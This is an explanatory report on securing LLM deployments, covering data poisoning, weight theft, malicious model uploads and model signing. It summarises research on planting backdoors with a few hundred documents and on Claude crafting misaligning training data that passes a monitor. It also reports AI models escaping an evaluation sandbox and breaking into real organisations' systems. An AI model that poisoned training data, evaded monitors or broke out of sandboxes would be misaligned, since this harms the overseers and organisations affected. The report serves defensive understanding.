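# System-level security for large language model deployments, from training data to hardware

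## What are the parts of an LLM deployment, and who attacks them?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Chatbots, coding assistants and agents (programs that let a model call other software and act on the results) all run on LLMs. The central part of an LLM is a file of numbers called weights. Developers produce the weights by training, a long computation that adjusts them until the model predicts a very large body of text well. Running the trained model to produce answers is called inference.

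Besides the model file, a working deployment needs data stores, download sites, web servers, access controls and racks of specialised chips, and an attacker can enter at any of them. System-level security means protecting the whole deployment. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025) cites a fault in ChatGPT's open-source components that exposed users' names, email addresses and payment details. Training the model to behave better would not have prevented that leak.

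Engineers classify attacks by the security property they break. Confidentiality means keeping something secret, and a thief breaks it by copying the model's weights. Integrity means keeping something unaltered, and an attacker breaks it by planting a backdoor in a model, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. Availability means keeping something working, and an attacker breaks it by flooding a data centre with traffic until it goes offline. These examples come from *AI Integrity* by Banerjee and Aarne (2026), who think companies protect availability unprompted because an outage immediately costs them revenue, while industry and government both give integrity too little attention. They seem right about the incentives, since customers notice an outage within minutes but might never notice a backdoor.

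### From collected text to the chip

Suppose a company trains its own chat model, offers it to the public and connects it to a few tools. The model is trained on text, most of it from public sources such as web crawls, code repositories and Wikipedia. Attackers have little reason to steal this text unless the company has added private records, but they have many ways to alter it, since anyone can publish a web page. Data poisoning means placing material in training data so that the resulting model behaves as the attacker wants. One defence is provenance, a record of where data came from and what has happened to it since. Attackers can also withhold data from models that keep learning from a live stream. Guo and Tomlinson (2026), in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warn that blocking the stream can keep the data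 from arriving in time.

Training happens in stages. Pre-training uses the bulk text, supervised fine-tuning uses requests paired with good answers, and alignment, in the narrow sense, uses people's rankings of rival answers to steer the model towards what they prefer and consider safe. Whoever writes the answers or rankings can corrupt them. A thief would target the training code, the curated data or a half-trained copy of the model during training. An attacker may need to do surprisingly little to stop the work. Guo and Tomlinson note that hardware in the largest centres fails daily, sometimes hourly, and that one failed machine can set off a cascade that halts a run of several weeks. They also note that, even without an attacker, a defective chip can return a wrong result without raising an error, and the mistake passes unnoticed into the model.

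The finished weights are the most valuable target in the chain. A thief with a copy can run the model elsewhere without the developer's safeguards. This risk has drawn interest to egress control, which limits what data can leave a network, where it can go and how fast. It has also drawn interest to the five security levels (SL1 to SL5) that the research organisation RAND uses to grade weight protection against increasingly strong attackers. An intruder who can write to the weights file could alter or destroy it. Legitimate changes to the weights can also carry risk. Developers often compress a model by storing its numbers less precisely, and *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues, 2026) cites work on models that look harmless at full precision but behave differently once compressed.

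Next, the company sends the model to its own servers, to a customer, or to a public hub such as Hugging Face, from which anyone can download models. The main danger at this stage is tampering. An attacker may replace the model file with another. To help users detect this, publishers can attach a hash (a short fingerprint computed from a file, which changes if the file changes) or a digital signature (a cryptographic mark showing that the holder of a certain key approved the file). An attacker may instead tamper with the software around the model. In December 2022, attackers reached users of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning framework, through a malicious component named torchtriton. Updates are a separate risk because they install themselves through a channel the user already trusts, often without anyone reviewing them.

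Once the model is deployed, user requests go through the serving stack, the software and machines that run the model and return its answers. Attackers can steal conversations from this stack. A rival can also copy the model's abilities through distillation, which means collecting its answers and training another model on them. Several customers, or tenants, often share the same machines, and one may learn about another through a side channel, which is information leaked through the timing, size, power use or another by-product of a computation. Attackers can alter the model's behavior through prompt injection, in which text in the model's input, perhaps from a web page it has just fetched, makes it follow their instructions and use its tools to carry them out. An attacker who only wants to stop the service can send requests that consume as much computation as possible.

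The bottom layer consists of accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic of training and inference, which hold the weights and users' text in memory as they run. If the operator does not clear that memory properly between jobs, the next tenant may find remnants of the previous tenant's data. Guo and Tomlinson also cite research in which attackers badly reduced a model's accuracy by causing memory errors on a graphics chip. An attack on power or cooling stops every layer above. Some chips offer a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part that keeps code and data hidden from the rest of the machine, including its operator. Hardware can also issue an attestation, a signed statement of which code and firmware it is running.

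Users' feedback flows back into the next round of training data, so an attacker who can only type into the chat window may still influence that data. A retired model also leaves behind weights that may still yield private data, access keys that nobody cancelled, and a name on a model hub that a stranger can claim.

### The attackers

Batzolis and colleagues sort attackers largely by the access they start with. This is more useful to a defender than sorting by motive, because an attacker's access determines which controls can stop them.

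Outsiders have no legitimate access to the deployment, so they attack through material the developer takes from public sources. In 2025 a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that became training data for DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, and users could then bypass the model's safeguards. Banerjee and Aarne stress that Pliny acted alone. Suppliers are closer to the deployment, because they run the hub that hosts a model, maintain a library that loads it or build the server it runs on. Any of them may be the attacker, or may be compromised first by someone else.

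An insider is a person or program that misuses legitimate access. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US intelligence research programme on backdoors in AI, warns against planning only for external threats, since people with legitimate access can more easily poison data, insert triggers or steal weights. Ordinary users also have valid accounts, but only for the public interface. Those who attack do so through that interface, and their accounts already get them past perimeter defences, so the useful controls are checks on input, filters on output and limits on what the model may do for them.

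States differ from other attackers more in resources than in position. A state can pose as an outsider, recruit an insider and tamper with hardware on its way to the data centre in a single campaign. Banerjee and Aarne open with a hypothetical example of this, in which foreign operatives combine stolen staff credentials with poisoned public code.

The last possible attacker is the model itself. Guo and Tomlinson count AI agents among the insiders, and two disclosures in July 2026 showed why. OpenAI (2026) reported that, during a test of hacking skill, its models had escaped a sandbox (an isolated environment for running code) and entered Hugging Face's production systems. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described Claude models that broke into the systems of three real organisations. The models had mostly mistaken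 these systems for part of an exercise. No human attacker directed either set of break-ins, and Anthropic saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked leaders in industry, government and civil society to rank what the field should do. Studying how an AI system might attack its own hosting infrastructure ranked fifth for cost-effectiveness. The paper discloses that some of its authors sell related services.

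### Dividing the system by place and by stage

A defender needs some way of cutting all this into pieces that somebody can be responsible for. NIST's draft, SP 800-239 of July 2026, cuts by place. Guo and Tomlinson take their layout from scientific supercomputers and divide the computing environment of an AI data centre into four functional zones:

- The computing zone prepares data, trains models and runs inference. It holds the accelerators, their fast memory and the networks that join thousands of chips into one machine.
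- The data storage zone keeps training data, models and the documents that a model may look up before answering. It often exchanges data with systems outside.
- The access zone faces the outside world. It authenticates users and administrators, and a gateway in it routes requests to the right servers, limits their rate and can filter their content.
- The management zone configures and watches the rest. It schedules jobs, manages identities, keeps logs and looks for anomalies.

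A user's question enters through the access zone, the computing zone produces the answer, sometimes using a document from storage, and the management zone monitors the traffic. The access zone carries far more risk than it would in a supercomputer, which does not answer questions from the public all day. The management zone is dangerous because administrators use it to restart and update servers through small controllers that work independently of the operating system, and an intruder there could do the same. The draft leaves out the building, the power and cooling controls, the supply chain and the staff, which NIST plans to cover in a related effort.

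Batzolis and colleagues divide a deployment by time. Their August 2026 model has 32 stages in four layers: six for data, nine for the model, five for distribution and twelve for the application. They start a new stage wherever there is a material change in who can attack, what is exposed or how an attacker would reach it. Fine-tuning and alignment have different potential attackers, although engineers commonly treat them as one step because the work is similar. People who curate the pairs of requests and answers can poison fine-tuning by planting instructions in those pairs. People who rank answers or train the reward model (a second model that learns to score answers as the rankers would) can attack alignment by corrupting the rankings or the reward model. Checking the request-and-answer pairs therefore doesn't protect a company against a dishonest ranker.

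The same test separates packaging a model from signing it, and running a server from answering a request on it. It also identifies thirteen stages that earlier frameworks had merged or left out, including decommissioning in most cases. Batzolis and colleagues treat the tools engineers use to build, test and release models as a separate layer alongside all the stages, because a single intruder there could insert a bad model, falsify its test records and silence the alarms. They call their test a heuristic, and they derived the stages from literature rather than measured attacks, so the count of 32 isn't definitive. They also observe that governance evidence accumulates late in the sequence, after the most important choices. The 32 stages don't include the chip or its firmware, which the NIST draft covers. The NIST draft leaves out the annotators and suppliers that the lifecycle model includes,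 so a defender would want to use both.

Moia and colleagues list seven design choices that also affect a deployment's exposure to attack, including where the data comes from, whether users share one instance of the model, and whether the model can access tools or the internet. Giving users separate instances can be safer, but it costs more.

### How security bears on safety

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) uses intent to distinguish two terms that people often use interchangeably. Safety means avoiding unintended harm, and security means withstanding deliberate attack. The paper's example is a message sent over a noisy line. A checksum, a number computed from the message, reveals accidental errors, but an attacker can alter the message and compute a new checksum to match. Detecting this requires a code that depends on a secret key.

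Safety still depends heavily on security. Developers train a model to refuse harmful requests, put filters around it and monitor its use. The refusals are in the weights, so someone who has the weights can train the refusals away. They can also leave out the filters, which are separate software. Monitoring needs logs, but an intruder can delete them, and the developer gets none from a stolen copy running on the thief's own machine. A thief with stolen weights is in much the same position as someone using an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds the safeguards of open-weight models much easier to remove than those of closed models, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes external safeguards such as content filters as trivial to disable.

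Security depends on safety in turn. Lin and colleagues point out that a model that accepts its input too readily, which they count as a safety flaw, is easier to manipulate through prompt injection. But security alone does not make a system safe. In their example, a medical system is protected against data breaches but still unsafe because of its biases. Singhal (2026) argues in *The Conscience Fallacy* that security enforces a policy written by the system's owner, whereas safety means that society tolerates the risk that remains across the whole system and the people using it. A gun in a locked safe is secure, but whether people get shot also depends on laws, training and norms. Singhal concludes that developers' safety frameworks mostly deliver security. That is debatable, since the frameworks do list harms to the public and Singhal grants that restricting a model's tools can lower real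 risk. The narrower claim that a company can keep perfect control of a model that gives dangerous advice is hard to dispute.

The July break-ins don't fit neatly into a distinction between safety and security based on intent. Lin and colleagues would classify a misaligned or mistaken model as a safety problem, but much of what would contain it is security engineering. For example, a sandbox has to contain the code inside it whether that code is malicious or just faulty.

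The table sets each layer of protection against the threats it should address.

| Layer | Typical protections | Threats it should address | Property mainly at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Provenance records, filters on incoming data | Data poisoning by outsiders, suppliers or annotators | Integrity |
| Distribution | Hashes, digital signatures, inventories of components | Substituted or altered models, malicious libraries and updates | Integrity |
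| Stored weights | Access controls, encryption, egress control | Theft or tampering by outsiders, insiders and states | Confidentiality, integrity |
| Public interface | Query logs, rate limits, account checks | Distillation | Confidentiality |
| Serving stack | Software patches, separation of tenants, limits on requests | Break-ins, leaks between tenants, side channels, floods of costly requests | All three |
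| Tools and agents | Narrow permissions, sandboxes, human approval | Prompt injection, a model acting outside its permissions | Integrity, confidentiality |
| Trusted hardware | TEEs, attestation | Spying by the machine's operator or another tenant, unapproved code | Confidentiality, integrity |
| Firmware, memory and building | Firmware checks, memory protection, physical security | Tampering beneath the operating system, induced memory errors, sabotage of power or cooling | All three |

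## Can tracking the origin of training data prevent poisoning?

Good records of where training data came from can stop someone from tampering with it after the developer has collected it. They do much less to prevent poisoning before collection, which is easier for an outsider. How serious this gap is depends on the attacker's goal and how much poisoned data it requires.

### What attackers want from poison

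The crudest aim of poisoning is to make a model worse at everything. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) measures roughly this kind of damage. It mixes either gibberish or answers that switch into French into clean training text, then compares the poisoned and clean models by their perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts text. Sensitivity to the poison depended on the model's size and how far its training had progressed. Developers have a fair chance of noticing such damage because they watch scores like perplexity throughout training.

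A backdoor is much harder to notice, because a tester who doesn't know the trigger has little reason to type it.

Poisoned data can also change a model's behaviour for all users, without a trigger. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) adds slanted public discussions to the training data, each favouring one of two rivals, and measures how often the trained model prefers the favoured one. After clean training, the smallest model, with 65 million parameters (weights), preferred it 55.3% of the time. When poison made up 0.1% of the training tokens (the word fragments a model reads), the rate rose to 73.9%. Even 0.001% shifted the rate by three percentage points.

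Much of this effect disappeared after the models learned to follow instructions. The smallest model kept about 40% of the shift, while models of 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15%. The trend is encouraging, though commercial models are far larger than any of these. It can also be hard to tell whether such a shift is an attack, since text that favours one brand over another may just reflect what people think.

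Text that a model retrieves while answering can also contain hostile instructions, but it doesn't change the model's weights, so it counts as prompt injection rather than poisoning.

### How many documents a backdoor needs

Researchers used to assume that a poisoner controlled a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. Under that assumption, larger models would be harder to poison, because they train on more text and the attacker would have to supply more poisoned text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*.

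The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They used about 20 training tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb for making good use of a computing budget, so the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text to separate the effect of model size from that of data size. They ran every combination three times, training 72 models in total.

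The backdoor was narrow, meant only to make the model produce gibberish when the prompt contained a trigger phrase. The team chose it partly because they could measure it right after pretraining, while many backdoors can be measured only after further training. They gave each model 300 ordinary excerpts, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of what it wrote. A rise of more than 50 with the trigger already meant visibly worse text.

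The backdoor failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every size with 250, and by the end of training with 250, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. The models learned the backdoor after training on roughly the same number of poisoned documents, regardless of how much clean text came in between.

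Souly and colleagues then resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German on a trigger. They varied the share of poison between 0.1% and 5%, and again the number of poisoned examples predicted success much better than the percentage did. They also fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply, on a trigger, with harmful requests that it otherwise refused. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

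Spot checks are unlikely to find this few poisoned documents. If ordinary documents were about as long as the poisoned ones, which averaged 1,680 tokens, the largest model's training set would contain about 155 million documents, and one in every 620,000 would be poisoned. A reviewer who read 10,000 documents at random would have less than a 2% chance of finding a poisoned one.

Anthropic's own account of the experiment gives several good reasons to interpret it cautiously. The pattern may not hold for models larger than 13 billion parameters, which is small by commercial standards. It also may not hold for more harmful behaviour, such as writing insecure code, which earlier researchers had found harder to plant. The team did not test whether a backdoor from pre-training survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, although further clean training did slowly weaken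 the German backdoor.

Anthropic also argues that the attacker's main difficulty is getting any particular page into a developer's training set, rather than the number of documents needed, because an attacker who could guarantee one page's inclusion could simply make that page longer. This seems right, and it favours provenance, which offers control over what enters the training set.

In *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers*, Bowers, Ali and colleagues (2026) poisoned the training data of a safety filter, a program meant to block harmful requests and answers. A small, constant number of poisoned examples was again enough to insert a backdoor, regardless of the size of the training set. Under some conditions the backdoor also made the filter less robust in general, which might reveal the attack.

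A post on the forum LessWrong, *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, reports the opposite pattern. Its poison made models fonder of Catholicism whenever a user mentioned Ronald Reagan. Training on 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as training on 4,000 and 6,000, so doubling the number of poisoned examples while keeping their percentage the same did not strengthen the attack. The attack was also unreliable. For example, it could not make a model fonder of Reagan when the subject was Catholicism.

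These experiments tested different behaviours at different stages of training, so their results may all be correct. A cautious defender would assume that a few hundred poisoned documents can be enough to plant a simple backdoor, and that even a huge amount of clean data may not prevent it.

### How a stranger's text gets into the dataset

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (Carlini and colleagues, 2023), the classic study of this problem, examines one weakness in how people share datasets. Some developers publish a list of web addresses instead of the data, for legal reasons or to save storage. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) warns that the content at those addresses can change or disappear. Whoever controls an address can change what a developer downloads after a curator has looked at the page.

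*From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a review of threats to generative AI, puts the cost of poisoning 0.01% of LAION-400M at about $60. LAION-400M is a list of about 400 million captioned images, so 0.01% is about 40,000 images.

Wikipedia has a different weakness, because developers usually train on a periodic snapshot of it, which can preserve vandalism that editors remove soon afterwards. According to Souly and colleagues' summary of the 2023 work, an attacker might have been able to alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens. Those tokens would make up about 0.27% of Dolma, a widely used open training set, which is more than a thousand times the share that later sufficed to poison the 13-billion-parameter model.

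The two weaknesses need different defences. A developer can detect that a page has changed since the curator saw it, but that check won't reveal vandalism that was already in the snapshot.

### How to build a record of origin

Suppose a developer is putting together a dataset of gardening advice, and a web crawler brings in a page about pruning apple trees.

Each entry should first record the source of the text, including the address, the time of collection, the publisher if known, the licence and the crawler version. It should also name any contractor or model that wrote the text and any annotators who labelled it. Zingg and colleagues point out that even fully published datasets often contain text from a model whose training outsiders cannot inspect, so it may be impossible to trace that text any further.

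Next, the developer stores a copy of the page together with its hash, so that anyone can later check whether the copy has changed.

A dataset has millions of pages, and it changes as people add and remove them. To identify one version, the developer can list the hashes of all its pages and then compute a hash of the list. Changing any page changes its hash and therefore the final hash, so one short string identifies the whole version. The developer then signs the final hash, as publishers can do with model files. The signature covers this exact version, but it doesn't show that anyone read the pages.

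Access control limits who can change the dataset before it is signed. Many people may need to read it, but few need to add to it, and fewer still need the signing key. It helps to have one person submit new data and another approve it, and to keep a log that neither can edit. Otherwise an insider could slip in a file just before signing and leave no trace.

Before the apple page can be used for training, software strips out the menus, discards duplicates, filters the text and converts it into tokens. Each step produces a new file with a new hash. A chain of custody links these files by recording each step's input hash, program version, output hash and who ran it. An investigator can use these records to trace the finished training file back to the original page. If one step's output hash doesn't match the next step's input hash, someone may have swapped the data between those steps.

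Provenance records need protection too. Batzolis and colleagues treat provenance as a separate security stage from versioning because an attacker who can edit the records can make poisoned data look legitimate. They also warn against recording too much detail, which can reveal sensitive information about a company's infrastructure. A sensible developer would also sign the records and store them where the people who handle the data can't change them.

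Now suppose the curator published the gardening dataset as a list of addresses and hashes, and another company downloads the pages three months later.

| Page | When the curator catalogued it | At download | What the hash check does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning apple trees | Sound advice | Someone has replaced the text with poison | The hashes differ, and the company discards the page |
| Feeding roses | Already poisoned | Unchanged | The hashes match, and the poison goes into training |
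| Making compost | Sound advice | The publisher has corrected a spelling mistake | The hashes differ, and the company loses a harmless page |

The check works as designed on all three pages. It correctly reports that the rose page has not changed, but this doesn't help because the page was already poisoned when the curator catalogued it. As the compost page shows, live web pages often change for harmless reasons, so a company that requires matching hashes will discard a lot of good text. Downloading a stored copy is better than fetching each page again, if the curator has the right to distribute one.

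Outsiders currently can't verify that a model's weights came from the dataset its developer published. Zingg and colleagues explain that training a frontier model twice on the same data yields two different sets of weights, so nobody can check a developer's account by repeating the run and comparing. Few organisations could afford to repeat it anyway. A dishonest developer could therefore publish a clean, signed dataset and train on something else.

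Researchers have proposed several ways to prove which data a model trained on. According to Zingg and colleagues, some are not robust enough and others add too much overhead. Training inside a trusted execution environment could also provide evidence, but so far this has been practical only for small models and fine-tuning.

### Why screening leaves gaps

Provenance describes where a document came from, so developers need another way to judge its contents. They usually screen the data by running a filter or a second model over it to look for harmful material. Two studies from autumn 2026 show how screening can fail.

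In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked Anthropic's model Claude to write training data that would make a small research model misaligned, meaning that it would behave badly well beyond the examples it had seen. The data also had to pass a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses on its own training data. The task was deliberately one-sided, and Claude could practise against the monitor. Given enough attempts, it succeeded, mostly by hiding the bad behaviour in fiction and role-play.

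An outside attacker would rarely have the monitor to practise on, and Anthropic uses other defences alongside it. Still, the result means that passing the monitor is weak evidence that data is safe if its author could tune it against the monitor. Provenance helps somewhat, because it can identify data whose author deserves suspicion. Developers also train on text written by models, so they have good reason to record which model wrote each text. If a model turns out to be untrustworthy, the developer can then find and remove everything it contributed.

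In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found a problem that would remain even if filters were much better at judging individual documents. They fine-tuned a small model on examples with a hidden connection between a user's name and answering in German. None of the examples contained any German, and a model trained only on them never answered in German. Adding clean examples of the same kind activated the backdoor, and the resulting model answered in German to 72% of prompts containing the name and to none of the other prompts that they tried.

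Clarke and colleagues suggest that because the name always appears with the task in the poisoned examples, the data doesn't show which of the two goes with German, and the model tends to connect German with the task. The clean examples contain the same task without the name and without any tendency towards German. After seeing both, the model connects German with the name. Their simple statistical model of this process reproduces the general shape of their results, though they call it a simplified hypothesis.

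The effect also appeared with more worrying behaviour, but was weaker. In one experiment, the poisoned examples showed an assistant gaming the grading of its work, as its system prompt (a standing instruction that precedes the conversation) asked it to. Under the same prompt, the model gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time before any training and 6.7% after training on these examples alone. With clean examples mixed in, the rate rose to 15.7%. Under an ordinary prompt, the rate stayed close to its starting level.

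Clarke and colleagues show that a batch of training data can look harmless when tested alone and still introduce a backdoor once it is combined with the rest of the data. This undermines an otherwise sensible use of provenance. A company that knows which supplier each batch came from might train a small test model on each batch separately and accept those that cause no trouble. It would instead have to test the mixture it plans to use.

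How much this matters for commercial models is not yet clear. The experiments mostly involved fine-tuning two small language models on data the researchers had built for the purpose. They didn't cover pre-training or the full fine-tuning of larger models. Given enough poisoned examples, one of the models also learned the German backdoor without any clean data.

Before mixing data, Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising features that reveal a document's source, such as a distinctive template or a tag naming the model that wrote it. They have not tested this. If they are right, a developer should keep the record of origin in a separate file, because a source label inside the training text could become a trigger.

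### Official advice and the quarantine rule

Government advice emphasizes record-keeping. In May 2025 the US National Security Agency, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the FBI and partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published guidance called *AI Data Security*. It recommends most of the measures described above, including provenance tracking, hashes, signatures on revised data and access controls.

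In its general catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, NIST tells organisations to enforce a policy on what information may move between systems, look for material that the policy forbids, and use human reviewers where a fully automatic decision isn't possible. NIST wrote the catalogue for computer systems of every kind, so each organisation has to decide what to forbid.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from a non-profit task force, supplies those details for AI developers that face the most capable states. It treats poisoned data much as a security team treats malware. Automatic detectors must first examine all outside data in a staging area that is physically separate from the developer's internal systems. Data that passes can then move inside, and the rest goes into quarantine.

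The rule covers anything a model might take as input, including code, images, audio and test questions as well as training text. Developers may set their own thresholds, but the draft calls for stricter ones where the risk is higher, such as for training data. Under the draft, developers should also keep samples of the attacks they catch and record which version of the detector screened which data. These version records are an especially good use of provenance, because when a better detector becomes available, the developer can find everything that only the old one had checked and scan it again.

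The weak point is robust detection, which the draft describes as "an open research problem". It says the best available measures are insufficient against sophisticated attackers. It proposes requiring investment in research, but lists as an open question whether the necessary breakthroughs will ever come.

Human reviewers may not catch what the detectors miss. The draft's overview presents human review as a step for all external data, but the detailed rule requires it only for data that the detectors have flagged, found ambiguous or failed to process. Developers may also review only a sample of the quarantined data. Data like Claude's, written to pass the detector, might therefore never reach a person. The staging area can reliably provide only a single entry point and a log of everything that came through it.

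### Which poisoning provenance stops, traces and misses

Provenance works best against someone who tampers with data that a curator or developer has already recorded. If a stranger takes over a catalogued web address, or an intruder edits a file in the data store, the file's hash no longer matches the recorded one and the developer can discard the file before training. This holds whether the attacker aims to degrade the model, plant a backdoor or shift the opinions in its output. But someone has to run the check, and the attacker must not be able to change the recorded hash or use the signing key.

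Provenance tracking is less effective against people who add data through the proper channels, such as contractors, annotators and suppliers, because their poisoned data gets a valid hash and signature like any other data. If testing or a tip-off later reveals a problem, the developer can see who supplied the data, identify every model trained on it and remove whatever else came from the same source. Knowing this may deter some insiders. If the poison has made the model generally worse, engineers can also return to the last good version of the dataset and work out what changed.

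Finding the source of poisoned data doesn't repair the model. Zingg and colleagues argue that quick fixes such as extra safety training are not robust, and that a reliable repair would probably require expensive retraining. If the poison came from the public web, the record leads to a web address, which may reveal nothing about who wrote the text. Even when investigators find a backdoor in a developer's own dataset, they may be unable to prove that the developer put it there, because someone else could have poisoned the material before it was collected.

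Tracking provenance doesn't catch poison that was already present at the source and attracted no suspicion. Pliny the Liberator left text for DeepSeek's crawler in public code repositories, and an accurate record would have just listed those repositories. Slanted discussions are even harder to catch because they can be spread across many accounts on reputable sites, and every entry in the record would still be true. The mixtures that Clarke and colleagues studied could pass a check of each individual source. A developer can reduce this exposure by taking less text from places that strangers can edit, but that means giving up much of the public web.

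## How can a user check that a downloaded model is genuine?

A downloaded model's files may contain ordinary malware, which attacks the user's computer as soon as the model is opened. They may also contain the wrong weights, which will run without any sign of trouble. Digital signatures let a user confirm that the files are exactly the ones a particular publisher approved. They don't establish that the publisher is trustworthy, and users still have few ways to check that.

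### How opening a model can run malware

Loading a model can infect a computer because some file formats store instructions along with the weights, which are only numbers. For years, programmers commonly saved models in pickle, a format built into the Python programming language. A pickle file holds instructions for rebuilding whatever the programmer saved, and the computer follows them when it loads the file. An attacker can add further instructions, such as one that downloads and starts another program.

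Safetensors, a newer format, avoids this because its files have no place for instructions that the computer would carry out. Each file has a short header that gives the name, shape and number type of each block of weights, followed by the numbers themselves.

But a model's weights usually come with other files, including configuration files, a tokenizer (which converts text into tokens) and sometimes Python scripts that load the weights or define an unusual design. These scripts are ordinary programs and can do anything the user can do. Hugging Face's software has a setting, trust_remote_code, that lets a model's own scripts run. Martinez (2026), in *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter on Hugging Face*, complains that developers switch it on out of habit because some legitimate models need it. Storing the weights as safetensors doesn't protect against a malicious script in the same folder. It also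 doesn't show whether someone has replaced the weights or trained a backdoor into them.

Malware can also arrive in the software that a model needs. The nightly test builds of PyTorch relied on a helper package called torchtriton, which the PyTorch team kept on its own server. In December 2022 someone uploaded a malicious package with the same name to PyPI, the main public collection of Python software, and the standard installer installed the public copy instead. The PyTorch team told anyone who had used that installer to get the Linux nightly build between December 25 and December 30 to remove that build. According to press reports, the malicious package was downloaded more than 2,300 times. It could steal login keys and files from the user's home directory, but only if the user's code imported it. PyTorch's stable releases were not affected.

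No check on a model file would have caught torchtriton. A lockfile would have helped, because it lists the exact version and hash of every package an installation may use.

In May 2026 attackers used a fake model to spread malware. OpenAI had released a small model called privacy-filter on Hugging Face in April. A few weeks later a new account named Open-OSS uploaded an imitation that copied the model's description word for word and included a script called loader.py. On Windows machines the script fetched a program that stole browser data, saved credentials and the recovery phrases of cryptocurrency wallets. According to Martinez, the imitation became the top trending model on the site within 18 hours, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes. Bots probably inflated both figures, so they don't show how many people the attack reached. The security company HiddenLayer identified the malware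 on May 7, and Hugging Face disabled the page soon afterwards.

HiddenLayer also found six related uploads from another account, all with the same kind of loader. Five had "GGUF", another format for storing weights, in their titles. A user who checked only the format of the weights would have missed the script uploaded with them.

Martinez recommends seven precautions. The simplest, and one of the best, is to copy the account name from the publisher's official website instead of trusting a search result. Another is to load a new model for the first time in a container without network access. The program that stole the data was never in the Hugging Face folder, so a virus scan of the folder would have found only a short script. That script could not have downloaded anything without a network connection.

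Martinez also advises users to pin the download to one exact version. Pinning protects them from later changes, but a user who had pinned the imitation would have kept getting the same malware.

### How to sign a model

People are bad at spotting look-alike names, and even the right name doesn't help if an intruder has replaced the model's files. Signatures let software check the model instead. In *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) describe a common signature format they developed through the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body.

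Suppose a publisher called Heron releases a translation model that consists of eight weight files, a configuration file and a tokenizer.

1. Heron computes a hash of each of the ten files.
2. It puts the file names and hashes into a list, called a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with a private key that only Heron holds, and publishes the manifest and signature together in a small separate file.
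4. A user downloads everything and checks the signature with Heron's public key. If it is valid, the manifest really came from Heron.
5. The user's software hashes the downloaded files and compares the results with the manifest.
6. If they match, the user can go on to load the model. If they don't, the user puts the folder in quarantine, where no program will open it, until someone has found out why.

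Step 4 matters because anyone who can replace a weight file can probably also replace a list of hashes. For the same reason, a hash on the download page is weak protection against an intruder at the hub. Such an intrusion is plausible, since OpenAI's models got into Hugging Face's production systems in July 2026.

Signing the whole manifest is also safer than signing each file. With separate signatures, an attacker could combine Heron's new weights with a tokenizer from an old release, and every signature would still be valid. A signed manifest specifies which files belong together. It also exposes added files, because the user's software hashes everything in the folder, and an extra loader.py would make the resulting list differ from the manifest.

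All of this depends on keeping the private key secret, because anyone who steals it can sign anything as Heron. The specification lets publishers choose how to manage their keys. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), which implements the specification, can use a key locked inside a hardware device. By default, it signs through Sigstore, an open-source service that removes the need for long-lived keys.

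*Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how to sign a model with Sigstore. An engineer or an automated training job logs in through a provider such as Google or GitHub, and Sigstore issues a certificate that ties this identity to a new key. The certificate lasts about ten minutes, long enough to sign a model, and the signer then throws the key away. Sigstore records the signature in a public log whose past entries nobody is supposed to be able to change.

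The log makes an unauthorised signature visible, but someone at the company still has to look for it. For this reason, publishers should monitor the log, according to the tool's documentation. The claim in Sigstore's announcement that the log prevents a rogue insider from releasing a model in the company's name therefore seems a little too strong.

Users have to tell the verification software whose signature they expect. Open-OSS could have signed its imitation of OpenAI's model, and the result would have been a valid Open-OSS signature. The check would have failed only for users who had specified OpenAI's identity. Sigstore suggests that hubs could verify signatures when a publisher uploads a model and show the result on the model's page. This would be much more convenient, but users would again be relying on the hub.

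Martinez wrote in May 2026 that tensor files, which hold a model's weights, had no industry-standard signing mechanism. OpenSSF had published its specification almost a year earlier, so the remark reflects how few publishers had adopted it more than the lack of a specification. The tool's October 2025 release was still labeled "alpha", meaning it was at an early stage of development.

### Bills of materials and admission gates

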